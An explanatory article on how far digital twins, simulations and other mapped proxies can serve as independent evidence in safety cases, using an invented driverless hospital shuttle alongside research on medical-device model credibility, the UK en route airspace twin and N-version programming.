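# How much digital twins and mapped proxies can independently confirm in a safety case

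## What are digital twins, mapped proxies and safety cases?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators in transport and medicine often require one before they certify a system. A digital twin is a computer model tied to one real system or process and updated with data from it. A growing share of the evidence in safety cases comes from digital twins, other simulations and other kinds of stand-ins, and somebody has to decide how much that evidence is worth.

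In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers around a hospital campus at 18 kilometres an hour. Its safety case includes the claim that the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is a person entering the shuttle's path while there is still room to stop. Real claims of this kind are difficult to support.

### Claim, argument and evidence

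*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim that states a property of the system, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument has levels. The top claim in the shuttle's case is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route. Narrower claims support it, including the one about 1 encounter in 1,000, and the evidence for those claims comes from track tests, trip logs, brake measurements and simulation results.

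The steps between the levels are short, but the claim depends on them. Suppose the developer stages 200 encounters on a test track and the shuttle stops every time. To apply that result to the campus, the case also needs the premise that the staged encounters resemble the campus ones in speed, light and sight lines. If that premise is false, the claim can be false even when every test report is accurate. Rushby gives an aviation example of the same problem. An engineer may argue that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, but the argument holds only if the aircraft has no other mode. A shuttle developer makes the same mistake by dividing encounters into day and night and overlooking low sun on a wet road.

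Older methods of assurance left most of this reasoning unwritten. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. They are justified largely by the good record of aircraft whose software followed them. A driverless shuttle has no such record, which is one reason to ask its developer to write the reasoning down. Somebody must then evaluate that reasoning. Rushby acknowledges that a safety case cannot amount to proof, that there is no generally agreed method for assessing arguments that fall short of proof, and that human reviewers tend to find what they hope to find.

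The developer writes the safety case, and safety assessors and the approving authority judge it. Under the new UN rules for automated driving, manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules rely on the safety case and do not prescribe a single pass/fail performance metric. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. One of the legal texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice of it on 30 July, and the countries party to the underlying agreement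 have six months from then to object.

### Models, shadows and twins

*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) found no common understanding of the term "digital twin" across disciplines. It sorted the literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, which differ in their automatic flow of data.

A digital model of the shuttle exchanges no data with the vehicle automatically. An engineer types in the mass and braking force from a data sheet, and the model changes only when somebody edits it. If the shuttle uploads its wheel speeds and brake temperatures every night and the model adjusts to them, the model is a digital shadow, because data flow automatically in one direction. In a digital twin, in this strict sense, data flow automatically in both directions. For example, the twin calculates that worn brake pads have lengthened the stopping distance and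 sends the shuttle a lower speed limit.

People use the term "digital twin" much more loosely than that. *From Digital Twins to Twinning Systems* (Lugaresi and Vangheluwe, 2025) cites a catalogue that held 112 definitions in May 2025, and widens its own vocabulary to bypass "the endless discussion about terminology". The international standard ISO/IEC 30173, quoted in Designing Buildings' *The ISO answer to what is a digital twin*, defines a twin by data connections that let the physical and the digital converge.

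Lugaresi and Vangheluwe begin with a question that is more useful for a safety case, asking which properties of the real thing the model is for. In their example, a geometric drawing of a resistor gives an engineer its shape but not its electrical behaviour, which requires the equation V = Ri, relating voltage, resistance and current. Similarly, a twin that predicts the shuttle's brake wear to the millimetre provides no evidence about whether the cameras detect a child in a dark coat.

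The return flow of data matters less here, because a twin's value as evidence depends on how closely it matches the vehicle, and being able to send the vehicle commands does not improve the match. The broad sense of "digital twin", a model tied to one real system and updated with data from it, therefore includes digital shadows.

### The UK government's definition

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) created the UK's official definition of a digital twin, which the government and the National Digital Twin Programme agreed on, according to Dstl's *Digital twin definition* (2025). Under the UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), a twin must match one known physical entity "to a known tolerance" and without statistical bias, and must predict how that entity would respond to a stimulus. It must also allow data to flow both ways, run fast enough for the decisions that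 depend on it, and respect real physical limits. The document lists safety-case development among the uses these requirements make possible.

Requiring a twin to be unbiased rules out errors that a tolerance alone would allow. Suppose the twin predicts the shuttle's stopping distance with a tolerance of 30 centimetres. If it is unbiased, its errors scatter around the true distance, some long and some short. A twin whose predictions were always 25 centimetres too short would stay within the tolerance but make the shuttle look safer than it is in every encounter. For complex twins, the definition requires only that the range of predicted values contain the true value within a stated percentile.

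A twin must also have a specified validation envelope and a list of assumptions, which limit what anyone may infer from it. Validation is the comparison of a model's predictions with measurements of the real system, and the envelope is the range of conditions within which the twin is known to match its counterpart. The UK text illustrates the list of assumptions with a car's brakes: a twin of the brake system may leave out the effects of a collision, provided the list records the omission. An assessor of the shuttle would want to read that list before the results.

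The UK text is more permissive about connection. A twin may run "disconnected", on simulated data alone, as long as its owner records that state, and it may even exist before the vehicle does. Kritzinger and Karner's scheme would class a twin with no automatic data flow as a digital model. Since the same software can have different names in different documents, an assessor should ignore the name and give weight to the tolerance only if somebody has measured it. Calling a model a digital twin in the British sense implies that its error is known, and a safety case needs evidence for that claim.

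The UK text also says that a twin must be "independent of the physical system", apart from the data it receives. This means the shuttle must keep working safely when the connection to the twin drops. This operational independence does not make the twin independent evidence of the shuttle's safety. The definition allows even a purely statistical model to qualify as a twin if its makers trained it on data from the object it represents.

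### Mapped proxies

Many stand-ins are not digital twins, and some are not even digital. "Mapped proxy" is a convenient term, though not a settled one in engineering, for any stand-in whose results people apply to the real system through a stated mapping. The mapping has to be written down so that a reviewer can challenge it.

To keep the parts separate, this section uses notation from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), a robotics paper that treats simulation as a proxy for real trials.

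- X is a real situation: one particular encounter on the campus, with its wet road, its parked van and its pedestrian.
- Y(X) is the real outcome. For the shuttle, let it be 1 if the shuttle fails to stop and 0 if it stops.
- g(X) is the simulated copy of that situation.
- f(g(X)) is the simulated outcome, which is what happens when the simulated shuttle meets the simulated pedestrian.

The shuttle's claim is then that the average of Y(X) over the encounters the campus produces is at most 0.001. A simulation yields only averages of f(g(X)).

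The paper needs g because a real kitchen table or street must be copied into a computer before it can be simulated, and the copying can introduce errors of its own. If the copy of a road omits a patch of oil, the error is in g, whereas if the copy is perfect but the program simulates the brakes as stronger than they are, the error is in f. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates robots at fine manipulation, uses nearly the same notation and builds its copies by 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Such a copy can look right from every angle and still have the wrong weight or friction, since neither shows in a photograph.

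A simulated copy of a recorded street scene is a clear example of a mapped proxy. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs logs of real drives with the output of a simulator that reconstructs the logged scenes, using the same driving policy in both. X is the stretch of road as it was during the drive, g(X) is the reconstruction, and f(g(X)) is a measurement in the simulated drive, such as the closest distance. When the vehicle leaves its original path, the simulator can also render new camera views, but it has to fill in part of the image because the cameras were never in those positions.

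A scaled test vehicle is a physical model that involves no simulation. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe call this sort of model an analog twin. Suppose the developer builds the shuttle at one tenth of its size. The full-size shuttle travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/2a = 5 metres to stop. If the small vehicle brakes equally hard, the engineers must run it at 5/√10, or about 1.6 metres per second. It then stops in half a metre, which correctly scales up to 5 metres. But the computer also takes 0.4 seconds to react, and the real shuttle covers 2 metres in that time. The small one, with the same computer, covers 0.63 metres, which scales up to 6.3 metres instead of 2. The mapping that works for braking therefore fails for reaction time, unless the engineers also shorten the delay by a factor of √10. A mapping always applies to a particular quantity,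 so a successful comparison for one quantity does not show that the mapping works for the others.

With near misses, the mapping is simple arithmetic. Suppose that records of human-driven buses show one crash for every 200 near misses, and that the shuttle has logged 30 near misses in 50,000 kilometres. X is that stretch of operation, g(X) is the count of 30, and f divides by 200, giving 0.15 expected crashes, or 3 per million kilometres. The only doubtful part is the figure of 200, which describes human drivers. A shuttle that brakes late but reliably could have many near misses and hardly ever crash. One that usually keeps its distance but occasionally fails to detect a person could hit someone without having logged any near misses beforehand.

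### Why not simply test the shuttle?

Evidence from real tests comes from the real system in its real environment, so its relevance is comparatively easy to show. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) puts this advantage first. But it applies only partly to the tests that developers can actually run. If they use a test track with a dummy as the pedestrian, they must still show that the track resembles the campus. In that respect, a track test is also a mapped proxy, though the difference between test and real conditions is smaller.

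Real tests cannot cover enough encounters. The most important ones are rare, so waiting for them on the campus is slow. Staging them with real people would expose those people to the harm that the safety case is supposed to rule out. Staging them with dummies takes track time, and a few repetitions are weak evidence. A shuttle that fails in 1 of 50 encounters on average would still get through 50 staged ones without a failure more than a third of the time. According to Hawkins and colleagues, simulation lets developers start testing before the vehicle is finished, create events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, and produce test cases quickly and cheaply.

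They list only one disadvantage, which is that every simulation is a model of the real world and its representativeness can be hard to justify. They ask for the verification plan to include that justification alongside the tests. How closely a simulation must match reality depends on what it is used to test. The University of York's *Using simulation* notes that a simulation of a vehicle's sensing has to correspond in detail to the raw data from the real sensors. A simulation good enough to test whether the shuttle plans a sensible stop may therefore be far too crude to test whether it detects the pedestrian.

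Suppose the developer does all this well. The twin receives the shuttle's logs every night, its predicted stopping distances agree with the measured ones, and it fails to stop in only 40 of 100,000 simulated encounters, or 0.4 in 1,000, which is comfortably within the claim. An assessor still has reason to hesitate. The twin's model of the brakes comes from the shuttle's own sensors, and its model of how pedestrians walk may come from the engineers who designed the shuttle. If those sensors or engineers were wrong, the twin's predictions could match the shuttle's data because both contain the same error. The logs also don't record some things that determine whether a person is hit, such as the grip of the road a few metres ahead or someone hidden from the cameras behind a parked van. So the assessor needs to know what the twin adds to the data the shuttle had already supplied, and what it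 can establish about things nobody measured.

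## How does a simulated result become evidence about a real system?

The shuttle's twin failed to stop in 40 of 100,000 simulated encounters, and the developer wants to claim that the real shuttle fails in at most 1 of 1,000. The inference has three steps:

1. The twin passes.
2. The twin represents the shuttle well enough for this use.
3. Therefore the shuttle passes.

The simulation supplies only step 1. Step 2, the representation claim that the twin matches the shuttle closely enough, needs its own argument and evidence. The average simulated outcome, f(g(X)), is 0.0004, and the upper bound claimed in the safety case for the average real outcome, Y(X), is 0.001. The inference therefore holds only if the twin understates the real failure rate by no more than 0.0006.

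Running more simulations does not correct an error in the model, such as a simulated road with too much grip, because every run repeats it. More runs reduce only the random error in the simulated figure, and another million would cut that from about 0.00006 to about 0.00002.

Ghetiu, Polack and Bown (2010) pointed out that simulation-based research has the same weakness, because errors or design flaws hidden in the software can bias the results. They proposed that researchers connect claims to evidence using the structured arguments of safety engineering. On that view, a safety case that relies on a twin needs to include a smaller case about the twin. The content of the smaller case depends on what the twin is for.

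### Finding failures, comparing designs and estimating rates

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulation shows and what happens in the corresponding real case. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) conclude that how much this gap matters depends on how people use the results. Finding failures, comparing versions of a system and estimating its risk in operation require different evidence.

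Finding failures is the least demanding use of a digital twin. Engineers search the twin for encounters in which the shuttle does not stop, then stage those encounters on the track. The twin can be wrong about most of them and still be useful if it leads engineers to real failures faster than their own guesses would.

When a twin is used to compare two designs, errors that affect both equally do not change their ranking. Suppose one version of the shuttle's software slows down whenever somebody stands near the kerb, and another keeps its speed and brakes late and hard. If the twin's failure rates are half the true rates for both versions, it still ranks them correctly. But a twin with too much tyre grip favours the version that brakes late, and may rank it first even if it is worse on a real road.

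Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use, because both the individual outcomes and the mix of encounters have to be right. Suppose the twin predicts the outcome of every encounter correctly, and the shuttle fails in 0.2 of 1,000 encounters on dry roads and 4.2 of 1,000 on wet ones. If 5% of the simulated encounters are wet but 25% of those on the campus are, the twin's overall failure rate is 0.4 in 1,000, while the real rate is 1.2 in 1,000 and the claim is false.

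### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is more benign than reality creates false confidence because real failures do not show up in it. A simulator can also produce false alarms, failures that do not recur in reality, and engineers then spend time on defects of the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers run matching scenarios in simulation and in reality and publish the full table of agreements and disagreements. An example with invented figures shows why the full table matters. The shuttle's developer runs 400 deliberately difficult encounters in the twin and repeats them on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

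| | Real shuttle fails | Real shuttle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Twin fails | 12 | 11 |
| Twin stops | 6 | 371 |

The twin's result matches the track result in 383 of 400 encounters, or 96%. But the twin missed 6 of the real shuttle's 18 failures, and 11 of the twin's 23 failures were false alarms. The twin looks cautious only because it fails more often overall. An assessor who saw only the 96% would not know about the 6 missed failures, which matter most to the safety case.

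A simulated failure that recurs on the track is stronger evidence than a simulated pass. Once the real shuttle has hit the dummy, the track test establishes the failure without the claim that the twin represents the shuttle. The twin only helped the engineers find the failure. A simulated pass is not evidence about the real shuttle without that claim, unless someone stages the same encounter for real, but the developer is simulating because nobody can stage 100,000 encounters.

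A reproduced failure shows only that the shuttle can fail under certain conditions, and the engineers still have to find out how common those conditions are. They also cannot safely dismiss a simulated failure after one uneventful track test, because a shuttle that fails one time in five in a particular encounter will get through a single attempt 80% of the time.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

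Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), a guide to using computer models in the approval of medical products, divides verification into two parts. In code verification, engineers look for bugs by running the program on problems with known answers. In calculation verification, they estimate the numerical error in the problem they actually want to solve.

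According to the braking equation, the shuttle needs 5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. If the program advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and holds the speed constant within each step, it gives 5.25 metres. Halving the step gives 5.125 metres, and halving it again gives 5.0625. The error halves each time, as theory predicts for this method, which is good evidence that the code is correct. If the error had stopped shrinking at 10 centimetres, the engineers would suspect a bug. But the program can pass this test and still be wrong about the shuttle, whose real brakes may be weaker than the equation assumes.

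Validation compares predictions with measurements, so it is impossible without measured data, as Viceconti and colleagues insist. The comparison gives a difference and an uncertainty in that difference. If the twin predicts a stop in 5.1 metres and the track crew measures 5.3 metres, give or take 0.3, the difference is within the uncertainty. The test has found no error, but it could not have detected a small one.

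Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction could be. The uncertainty comes from simplifications in the model, numerical error and inputs that aren't known exactly, such as road grip or passenger weight. Viceconti and colleagues distrust a model whose form is highly uncertain, even if it agrees with experiment, because the agreement may not extend to new predictions. They also warn that extra detail can make a model less credible, since each added parameter needs a value and some of those values are poorly known.

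The validation domain, or validation envelope in the UK definition, extends only as far as the measurements. If the crew measured stops only on dry asphalt, stops on wet leaves are outside it. Physics can justify some extrapolation, for instance to a slightly heavier load, but the justification weakens as conditions differ more from those measured.

Data that engineers used to tune a model cannot also test it. The real shuttle, travelling at 18 kilometres an hour, covers 2 metres while it reacts and 5 while it brakes. Suppose the engineers wrongly set the twin's reaction time to 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, then adjust its braking force until it also stops in 7 metres. A test at 9 kilometres an hour would expose the mistake, because the twin stops in 2 metres and the real shuttle needs 2.25. Setting some data aside before tuning helps, but if all the data come from one speed, the twin will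 match the held-back runs too.

### How much proof is enough?

The acceptable error depends on the decision. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flowing blood stays below the shear stress that damages red cells. An engineer can compare that model's error with the gap between the predicted stress and the damaging stress. For the shuttle, an error of 30 centimetres doesn't matter if the twin stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian, but if it stops only 20 centimetres short, the real shuttle could hit them.

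The American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure in its 2018 standard V&V 40, written for models of medical devices. As Viceconti and colleagues describe it, the user first states the question of interest, which is the decision to make, and the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering it. The user then assesses the model risk, meaning the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines two things:

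- **Model influence** is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

The higher the model risk, the more verification and validation the user must do, and the closer the validation tests must come to the context of use. According to slides about the standard on the IMAG wiki, a biomedical modelling site, a user who can't provide the required proof can give the model a smaller role. For example, the shuttle's developer might test wet-road driving on the track instead of relying on the twin for it.

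In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied the standard to the titanium plates that surgeons use to fix broken ribs, using one model for two purposes. In a design change, the manufacturer adds screw holes and relies on the model alone to show that the plate bends no worse than before. To extend the product line, the manufacturer makes plates in new curved shapes and also tests them on a bench, so the model only supplements the tests. A wrong decision would have a medium consequence in both cases, such as another operation, but the design change carries the higher model risk because no other evidence supports the decision.

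The model agreed with bench tests to within 5%, and it predicted that the extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee acknowledge that nobody physically tested the plates with extra holes, so this prediction rests on the model alone. A model that may be 5% off can support a difference of under 0.2% only if its errors are nearly identical for the old plate and the new one. That is plausible for plates of the same metal in the same test, but a bench test would have checked it.

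### Predicting before measuring

The strongest ordinary check on a model is a blind prediction, which the modellers record before anyone measures the result. The shuttle's developer would freeze the twin, write down its predicted stopping distances for 12 wet-road runs with a 95% range for each, and agree on what counts as failure. Another team would then run the tests and compare the results with the predictions. The modellers could not adjust the twin to fit the results, drop runs it predicted badly or switch to a measure that made it look more accurate.

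The test also checks the twin's stated uncertainty. Suppose 4 of the 12 measured distances fall outside the twin's predicted ranges. If the ranges were right and the runs independent, that many misses would happen in only about 2 of 1,000 such trials, so the ranges are too narrow even if the twin's average prediction is good.

*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) states that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against prospective, well-controlled bench tests. A prospective test is blind only if the modellers cannot see the measurements until their predictions are final. Even a successful blind prediction is evidence only for the conditions tested, and an error that affects both the prediction and the measurement can go undetected.

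### When the real system changes

A prediction that was correct in May may be wrong in November, when the brake pads have worn. Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023), in *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*, considered this problem for a seabed battery that must close a safety valve if power from the surface fails. They propose connecting the battery's control software to a twin of the battery and injecting faults, such as drifting sensors and lost data. If a run comes close to violating a safety requirement, the next run uses harsher conditions, until a run violates the requirement or the engineers have tested enough.

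Over the years, the real battery will drift away from its twin, often for unclear reasons. A low voltage, for example, could result from higher internal resistance, lost capacity or slower movement of ions. Björklund and colleagues argue that the twin need not identify the cause, provided engineers show that the software is safe under every possible cause. They would therefore let engineers update the twin's parameters, or replace a part with a similar one, without assuring the twin again. They would require requalification for new behaviour, such as that introduced by a circuit that moves charge between cells instead of draining the fuller ones, or by software that detects short circuits.

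The argument is sound only if the original checks covered the values an old battery reaches, which are hard to measure on a new one. It works better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur, because the failure rate depends on the battery's actual condition. Björklund and colleagues reasoned from a theoretical case and left testing their proposal to later work.

### The twin of UK en route airspace

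King and Nicholson (2021), in *Digital Twins for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for existing ways to assure such twins and found no substantive solution. They derived principles meant for any sector using a refined form of grounded theory, which builds general categories from source material. They also had the principles peer-reviewed. This process can make the principles credible, but only applying them to a working twin can show whether they are sufficient.

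Project Bluebird has made a detailed attempt to assure a working digital twin. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services. Its twin reproduces the traffic handled by the London Area Control Centre and is used to train and test AI agents that give instructions to aircraft. In January 2025, assessors rated one agent unsatisfactory in all four competencies of a course adapted from the training of human controllers. In August, they rated it satisfactory in three. Whether those ratings are evidence of how the agent would handle real traffic depends on how well the twin represents that traffic.

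*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for that representation claim. Its goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy is closeness to measured data, and fidelity is how realistically and completely the twin represents the airspace. Six items of context define the terms and limit the scope: the airspace, the training course, the twin itself, the intended uses, and the meanings of sufficient fidelity and sufficient accuracy. The twin covers civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, so it includes the busy approaches to London's airports only in simplified form.

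Eleven property claims, in four groups, support the goal claim.

| Part of the twin | Main comparison | Property claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The data are relevant (1) and of good quality (2) |
| Virtual environment | The processed data | The twin represents real data (3), replays past flights (4) and generates realistic new scenarios (5) |
| Trajectory predictor | The replayed flights, or the training college's simulator | Predictions match the college's data (6) and real flights on average (7), with realistic uncertainty (8) |
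| AI agents | The standards for human controllers | The connection preserves accuracy (9), and people can assess the agents' performance (10) and plans (11) |

The division lets engineers trace an error to its source, but each group depends on the ones before it. For example, radar positions enter the twin every 6 seconds. The replay and the predictor both use those intervals, so comparing the two cannot reveal the rounding error. Keane and colleagues therefore measure that error separately, against the radar data.

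*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for some of the claims. The researchers predicted the descents of Boeing 737-800s over one week and compared the twin's average error with that of BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance.

| Average error in descent | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 |
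| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The improvement is large, but Keane and colleagues treat beating BADA only as a minimum. If an error of 566 feet per minute persisted for two minutes, the predicted aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet above or below the real one. Controllers must keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and the predictor's training data come from July to September 2019. Pepper and colleagues do not state whether they excluded that week's flights from training. The figures may therefore partly reflect how well the predictor fits data it was trained on.

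Keane and colleagues did use held-out flights to check the twin's uncertainty. They compared how long real and simulated aircraft took to reach the bottom of their descent. The two distributions differed by an average shift of about 32 seconds, and at the widest point the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. They set no fixed limit for such differences, and began by judging whether the distributions looked alike. Without a limit, the comparison can describe how closely the twin matches real flights, but it isn't a test the twin could pass or fail.

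Pepper and colleagues also replayed 31 training exercises, each of which trainees had run 32 times in NATS's own simulator. The average errors stayed well below the instructors' suggested limits of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. This supports using the twin for examinations, because the aim there is to reproduce the college's simulator, but it adds no evidence about real aircraft.

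Keane and colleagues write that they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin for its intended use. They describe the case as a map of the evidence to produce and the thresholds each piece must meet. The case concerns accuracy and fidelity, not safety. They would want stricter thresholds, a deliberate search for ways the twin can fail, and measures of its worst errors as well as its average ones before anyone used it in live operations. They assume they can assure the twin separately from the agents, but acknowledge that the two together might behave in ways that neither reveals alone.

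### What driving researchers compare their simulations with

Many studies compare simulated driving tests with reality, but few extend the comparison to safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of the 235, 76% address reducing the gap, and 94% report a validation or measurement procedure.

The 94% sounds reassuring until one looks at what the studies compared. Lambertenghi and colleagues found direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality in 132 of them. They also classified what each study used as its reference:

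- In 55 studies, the reference was real for the road scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle. Fifty of these included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.
- In 49, the scene and the sensing were real, but the reference did not include control of a vehicle.
- In 40, the reference included none of the three.
- In 14, the reference was itself entirely simulated.

Recorded images can show whether a simulated camera image is realistic. But a recording stays the same whatever the car does, so it cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Testing a claim about driving requires a setup in which the car's actions change what its camera captures next.

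The measurements are just as uneven. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort metrics into four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, and three use all four. Sensing metrics appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Better images may not change how a car behaves, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car only just stops in time. To show that a discrepancy matters, researchers must trace it from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the test verdict. A study can use several families of metrics without doing this, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not establish how many studies did it.

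These counts cover only peer-reviewed papers published in English since 2018, so they leave out unpublished industrial work, which may be better or worse. Two simulators can agree because both contain the same mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues ask future researchers to judge simulators against an independent reference, and toolmakers to document what their simulators have in common.

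## When is a twin's evidence independent of the system it models?

A shared error is a mistake in data, assumptions or code that affects both a system and its twin. Two simulators can also share errors, but the risk is greater for a twin because its developer builds it from the system's own documents and data.

### How a twin inherits errors

The shuttle and its twin share at least six things through which an error can reach both. The errors in this table are invented.

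| Shared source | An error that reaches both | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They assume that nobody on the campus moves faster than a walk | Video of the campus at visiting time |
| Design documents | A data sheet overstates the braking force | A stopping test |
| Sensor data | The wheel-speed sensor reads 5% low | A speed gun beside the road |
| Software | The code that predicts where people will walk also moves the simulated people | A pedestrian model that somebody else wrote |
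| Team | The engineers think wet leaves are harmless and leave them out | A bus driver who knows the route |
| List of scenarios | Nobody thought of a person stepping out from behind an open van door | Accident records from other sites |

The twin has to run the shuttle's real driving software, since that is what the developer is testing. But its evidence is less independent when the same software also helps create the simulated surroundings. Suppose the developer reconstructs campus scenes from the shuttle's logs and uses the shuttle's own detector to locate the pedestrians in them. Anyone the detector missed is absent from the reconstruction, so the simulated shuttle drives through the space where that person was and passes the test. A simulator and a driving system trained on the same recordings can similarly share errors.

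Real-world data are not necessarily independent of the twin. For each study of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded separately which real-world information went into the simulation and which was used to evaluate it. An assessor can sort the shuttle's data the same way, but should also ask where the evaluation data came from. If the shuttle calculates its stopping distances from the wheel-speed sensor, next month's distances will agree with a twin tuned on that sensor, and both will be 5% short. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror made this mistake when they shaped and checked it with the same faulty instrument.

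### What independence means

Two good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature, and nobody thinks less of them for it. What matters is whether their mistakes coincide. Two pieces of evidence are independent, for a given claim, if they err independently given whether the system is safe. For an unsafe shuttle that faces both the twin and a track test, this means:

P(passes both | unsafe) = P(passes twin | unsafe) × P(passes track test | unsafe)

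The same must hold for false alarms about a safe shuttle. Suppose the twin wrongly passes an unsafe shuttle 5% of the time and the track test does so 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass it 0.5% of the time. If one false belief about wet leaves causes all of the twin's mistakes and the track crew shares that belief, both could wrongly pass it up to 5% of the time.

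*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) points out that evidence can be independent given a system's exact failure rate without being independent given only whether the system is safe, because "unsafe" covers many failure rates. Suppose an unsafe shuttle is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2 or 20 in 1,000 encounters. It has a 34% chance of getting through 200 staged encounters without a failure. If it does, its chance of getting through another 200 is 65%, because the first success makes the lower rate much more likely. Multiplying 34% by 34% would understate the chance of passing both tests, even though they share no error. The calculations below therefore take "unsafe" to mean one particular failure rate, say 5 in 1,000.

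### The limit that a shared error sets

The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability that a safe shuttle passes divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. After a pass, an assessor multiplies the odds that the shuttle is safe by this ratio. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends the ratio's logarithm, known as Good's measure, as one way to judge how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

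Let q be the probability that an unsafe shuttle passes in the twin because of a shared error, and let r be the probability that it passes by luck when there is no such error. Then:

P(pass | unsafe) = q + (1 − q)r

More runs push r towards zero but do not change q. A safe shuttle passes with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/q.

Suppose the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the shuttle is safe, a probability of 90%, and sets q at 0.05. After a short simulation campaign with r at 20%, a pass raises the odds to at most 37.5 to 1. A longer campaign that cuts r to 1% raises them to at most 151 to 1. Even unlimited runs can't raise them above 180 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. If the hospital wants 1,000 to 1, the developer has to find other evidence or reduce q.

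A second twin might help. In the table, the second twin has the same q as the first, the shuttle must pass in both, and the number of runs is unlimited.

| Evidence | Unsafe shuttle passes | Likelihood ratio, at most | Odds of safety, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twin | 5% | 20 | 180 to 1 |
| A second twin that errs independently | 0.25% | 400 | 3,600 to 1 |
| A second twin that misses half of what the first misses | 2.5% | 40 | 360 to 1 |
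| A second twin with all the same errors | 5% | 20 | 180 to 1 |

A second twin that misses half of what the first misses gives a tenth of the benefit of a fully independent one, though it may sound fairly independent.

Ideally, the assessor would estimate q from earlier projects by counting how many vehicles later found to be unsafe had passed in their twins. Few developers will have such a record, and the simulation results alone don't reveal q, so it is usually a judgement. It differs from the share of individual encounters that the twin gets wrong, since a twin that misses a third of the real failures may still show enough of them to reject the shuttle. An assessor who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 should use the average, 0.05, which allows a ratio of 20. Averaging the two ratios, 100 and 11, would give 56 and overstate the evidence almost threefold.

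### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before digital twins. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Engineers expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at one university in Virginia and one in California wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily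 tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Program 20, from California, failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests overall, but those included all 323 tests that program 8, from Virginia, failed. An engineer using program 20 to check program 8 would have noticed program 8's failures only if the two gave different wrong answers.

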